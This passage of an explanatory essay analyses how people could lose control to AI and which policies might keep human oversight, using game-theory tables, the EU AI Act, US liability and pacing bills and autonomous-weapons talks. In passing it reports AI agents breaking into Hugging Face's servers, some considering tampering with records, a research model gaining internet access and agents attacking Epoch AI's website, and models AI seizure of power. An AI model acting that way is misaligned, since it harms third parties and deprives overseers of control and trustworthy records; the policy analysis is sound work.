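Even if all five links held, a seizure might not follow. If it followed in a third of such cases, the chance of a seizure by this route would be about 5 per cent. People could also lose control by other routes. Mowshowitz points out that gradual disempowerment threatens even those worlds that would have survived a faster disaster. Suppose the chance is 5 per cent for a seizure from a laboratory, 5 per cent for delegation that people can never reverse, and 10 per cent for a seizure by people using AI. If the four routes are independent, the chance that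 at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 23 per cent.

If the sequential view were completely wrong, the total would still be 19 per cent. Someone can therefore be very worried about losing control to AI while thinking the sequential view is probably false. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that blocking a step reduces the risk from that path but may leave others open. The routes are not independent, since the same badly trained model could seize power from a laboratory or from the companies that bought it. Finding a flaw in that model would make both routes look more likely but would not show that delegation leads to seizure.

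## What could stop the sequence?

A furniture maker that stops approving orders only because its rivals have stopped might welcome a law that made everyone keep a buyer. Suppose there are just two furniture makers, and each decides whether to keep human oversight. The table gives their annual profits in millions of euros, with the first company's profit first:

| | Second company keeps oversight | Second company drops it |
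|---|---|---|
| First company keeps oversight | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First company drops it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both companies earn less when neither keeps oversight than when both do, for example because competition passes the savings on to customers while the costly mistakes remain. But if the second company keeps oversight, the first earns 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If the second drops oversight, the first earns 2 by dropping it too and 1 by keeping it. The first company therefore earns more by dropping oversight whatever the second does, and the same is true for the second, so both drop it and earn 2 each instead of 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one Salib and Goldstein describe between humans and AI.

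### Changing the payoffs

Suppose a government makes any company that drops oversight pay a penalty P. Dropping oversight then earns 4 − P if the rival keeps it and 2 − P if the rival doesn't, while keeping it still earns 3 or 1. If P is more than 1, keeping oversight is better in both cases, so neither company has to trust the other.

Penalties have to be larger when companies can escape them. If a company gains 1 million euros by dropping oversight and inspectors catch one offender in ten, the fine must exceed 10 million to deter it, and a small furniture maker might not have 10 million. Penalties also have to rise with the gain. If faster AI raised the gain to 3 million, even a certain penalty of 2 million would no longer be enough. Cheaper supervision, perhaps through a guardrail such as Scientist AI, would help by reducing the gain.

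If the law covers only the first company, that company keeps oversight and earns 1, while its rival drops oversight and earns 4. The standard objection to almost every measure of this kind is that rivals outside the rule gain. Stock exchanges avoid the problem by pausing trading for every firm at once.

Companies can sometimes keep such a bargain without a government. Suppose each keeps oversight for as long as the other does, and drops it for good if the other ever cheats. A cheat gains 1 million this year and loses 1 million in every later year. If it values each year's profit at δ times the previous year's, cheating doesn't pay when

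δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,

which means when δ is at least one half. Most companies care about next year that much. But each has to be able to see whether the other is cheating, and a company that expects to win the whole market this year has no later years to worry about. AI developers may be in that position if they believe that the first to automate research will stay ahead permanently.

The table also assumes that the companies are better off with oversight. If they would earn 5 each without it, they have no dilemma and will oppose the law. A government could still have a good reason to pass it, because other people may bear the losses.

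### Europe's duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it is doing, override it and stop it.

This duty does not apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that EU governments approved a delay for high-risk systems in June 2026. The duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as education or hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. A system that buys timber probably falls into neither group, however autonomous it is.

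The duty also falls mostly on the company that sells a high-risk system, while the company in the table is the customer, which decides whether to keep the buyer. The seller has to build in ways to oversee the system or tell its customers what measures to take. The customer has to assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if a serious risk arises. But *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Act does not clearly require the customer to carry out the measures the seller specified.

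The rules are also harder to apply to agents. Article 14 mentions a stop button, which is useful only if someone recognises when to press it. Automatic shutdown needs a list of triggering events written in advance, and an agent working in unfamiliar situations will meet events that nobody listed. Returning a system to an earlier safe state doesn't undo a payment it has already sent. The seller may not know enough about the agent to support close oversight, because it often builds the agent on another company's model and the Act doesn't make that company disclose enough.

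National authorities will have to find the breaches, partly from the automatic records that high-risk systems must keep. Such a record could show that a person pressed "approve" 800 times in a day, but finding out whether she had read anything would take more investigation. The maximum fine for breaking these duties is 15 million euros or, for large companies, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of a billion euros, the maximum is 30 million, so saving 3 million by dropping oversight would break even at a one in ten chance of that fine. *Regulating AI Agents* expresses doubt that governments have the expertise and money to supervise agents well, so the real chance may be lower.

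The Act covers anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, including foreign software companies, but their customers abroad can sometimes avoid it. A manufacturer in another country could run an unsupervised system at home and still export its products to Europe, so a European competitor would have some grounds for complaint.

### Making developers pay for unintended actions

Liability makes companies pay for harm but lets them choose their own precautions, unlike an oversight duty, which specifies the precautions. Three members of the US Congress, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), it includes civil penalties for developers of the most advanced models and an emergency power to stop dangerous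 ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a later discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face was such a third party when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers.

Whether liability deters developers from dropping oversight depends a good deal on what victims have to prove. Suppose dropping oversight saves a developer $1 million a year but raises the yearly chance of a $50 million accident from 1 to 4 per cent. The expected damage rises by $1.5 million a year, so a developer that always has to pay for accidents keeps its oversight. If victims can prove their case only half the time, the developer expects to pay an extra $750,000 a year, which is less than it saves, so it drops oversight.

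In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. That is difficult from outside because AI developers reveal little about how they test their models and manage risks (*Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, has written a model bill for American states that would introduce strict liability for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control.

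In a negligence case, a developer might point to an approval step as evidence of care even if the reviewers approved everything. Under strict liability that evidence wouldn't help, so the developer has a reason to pay for oversight only where it prevents harm. But the developer might just as well replace the reviewers with a better automatic monitor, so liability does more to make agents safer than to keep humans in the loop.

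Who is liable also matters. If only developers are liable, the furniture maker has no new reason to employ a buyer, though the developer has a reason to sell it an agent that asks before doing anything drastic. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents face civil and criminal liability for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

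None of these proposals is law. If one passed, victims would do much of the detecting, since a company that loses money to an agent has a strong reason to find out whose agent it was. The company may fail if the agent has tampered with the records, as some of the agents at Hugging Face considered doing. A victim could in principle sue a foreign developer, but collecting damages is hard if the developer has no property in the victim's country, so developers abroad could still have an advantage.

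Liability works best against small incidents, in which an agent exceeds its authority and the developer can still pay for the damage. It is weaker against very large ones, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and useless after a successful seizure of power, when no court could make anyone pay. It might still help prevent a seizure, because developers who had to pay for every minor break-in would have more reason to find out why their agents keep attempting them.

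### Slowing the race

The SAFE AI Act draft would also let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before even internal use, which would give the evaluators a fair chance of noticing a breach.

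The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months. If Claude keeps taking over Anthropic's research at the current rate, little human-led research might be left to protect by then. Two rival bills would also let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

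Many people inside the companies want some way to slow down. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting the pace together. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that they asked for preparations, not a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

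The letter is good evidence that people in the race see it as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes it the same way. The letter is weaker evidence of what most employees think, because by one count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening.

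The companies can't easily solve this by agreement. One signatory from OpenAI mentioned antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. An agreement to train models more slowly could look like a cartel, but a government rule would not. The US government has already delayed releases. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of a model.

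Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than the letter. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly because work on the risks was not keeping up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. It would also give the government a say over the pace of development and set a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build ever better successors without people. Under the suggested limit, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

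Such a wait matters more as research speeds up. Suppose the next generation of models takes 12 months to build, and each generation then halves the time needed for the one after it. A three-month wait between generations changes the dates like this:

| Generation | Arrives without a wait | Arrives with a three-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| First | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| Second | Month 18 | Month 21 |
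| Third | Month 21 | Month 27 |
| Fourth | Month 22.5 | Month 31.5 |

The wait limits later generations to two by the end of month 24 and at most four a year. Without it, they would all arrive before the end of that month, however many there were. Real research would run into other limits first, but the wait gives people a fixed time to study each model when nothing else does.

Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Axios describes the same fear among American companies and politicians, who worry that slowing down alone would give China the lead. Along with the speed limit, Amodei proposes talks with China and continued restrictions on selling it advanced chips. The plan is still a proposal. If Congress adopted it, developers subject to American law would have to comply, and the evaluators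 inside their offices could check whether a new model was already working on its successor.

### Would the rules protect the leaders?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Amodei had acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had already drawn this accusation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. He objects to letting the industry police itself.

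Another complaint is that Anthropic wants too little regulation. In October the news site Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than before.

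Whether a rule protects the leaders depends a lot on how its burden varies with a company's size and position. If testing costs every developer $50 million a year, it takes 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $100 million, so the rule protects large companies. A speed limit on the strongest models tends to do the opposite, because the leader has to wait while others catch up. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore more convincing against expensive testing requirements than against the speed limit, which would hold Anthropic back for as long as it leads.

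### When one company stops on its own

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. No law required the pause. OpenAI decided when to stop and restart, and its competitors were free to continue. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the attack on Hugging Face in July had already forced the company to pause training.

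The pause led to some lasting changes. OpenAI says that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Agents working at the pace of those that attacked Epoch AI's website would still make about 120 more requests in that time. Both changes address the last step in the argument by reducing what a misaligned agent could do with the access it has, but they don't reduce the pressure to automate research.

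The pause lasted 12 days. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose about an eighth of its lead in that time, while one only ten days ahead would fall behind. OpenAI probably lost less than 12 days of progress. When it restricted its Astra model in August, researchers moved most of the work to other models, and they could have done something similar in September. But a pause that lets researchers keep working at nearly the same speed also does less to slow the race.

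Anthropic has made a similar choice. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Amodei, revealed in November that the company had delayed training. Amodei believes that such choices can spread without a law. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the two-company game, this amounts to a bonus for keeping oversight. If the bonus were worth more than 1 million a year in better staff or extra customers, keeping oversight would pay without any penalty.

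This probably works for practices that outsiders can see, such as letting in independent evaluators. It is less likely to work for how carefully employees read an agent's records, because job applicants can't compare companies on that. Amodei also admits to a tension in the strategy, since leading the field gives a company more influence but also speeds everyone up.

Voluntary measures are hard to rely on when the pressure is greatest. In a letter to the Senate published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition argues that voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow. OpenAI did pause when it saw a danger, but if it had restarted after two days, outsiders might never have known.

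### Rules for autonomous weapons

Armed forces face the same game, but no government has authority over all of them to collect a penalty. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, a report by The Science Diplomat, says that experts have two years to draft a text. The governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has resisted binding rules.

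For now, the decision does not require anyone to keep a human in the loop. The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating about a year before the experts finish. Decisions at the conference also require consensus, so a single government can block a text or weaken it until it changes little.

Governments used the same forum in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army depended on them. They failed to agree there on a full ban on anti-personnel landmines, so a group of countries negotiated one elsewhere in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced they would leave the treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which was free to use the mines. An agreement on autonomous weapons that left out a major army could break down in the same way.

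An agreement on the most advanced AI might need fewer countries. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, thinks the United States and China could begin on their own, with other countries joining later. As a modest start, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei. A hotline wouldn't limit what either country builds, but it could give each side some of the information about the other that the repeated game requires.

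That is especially hard with weapons. Inspectors can count missiles and measure their range, but a drone that waits for a pilot's approval looks the same as one that doesn't. Even if inspectors examined the drone's software and found that it needed approval, the army could install a different version the next day.
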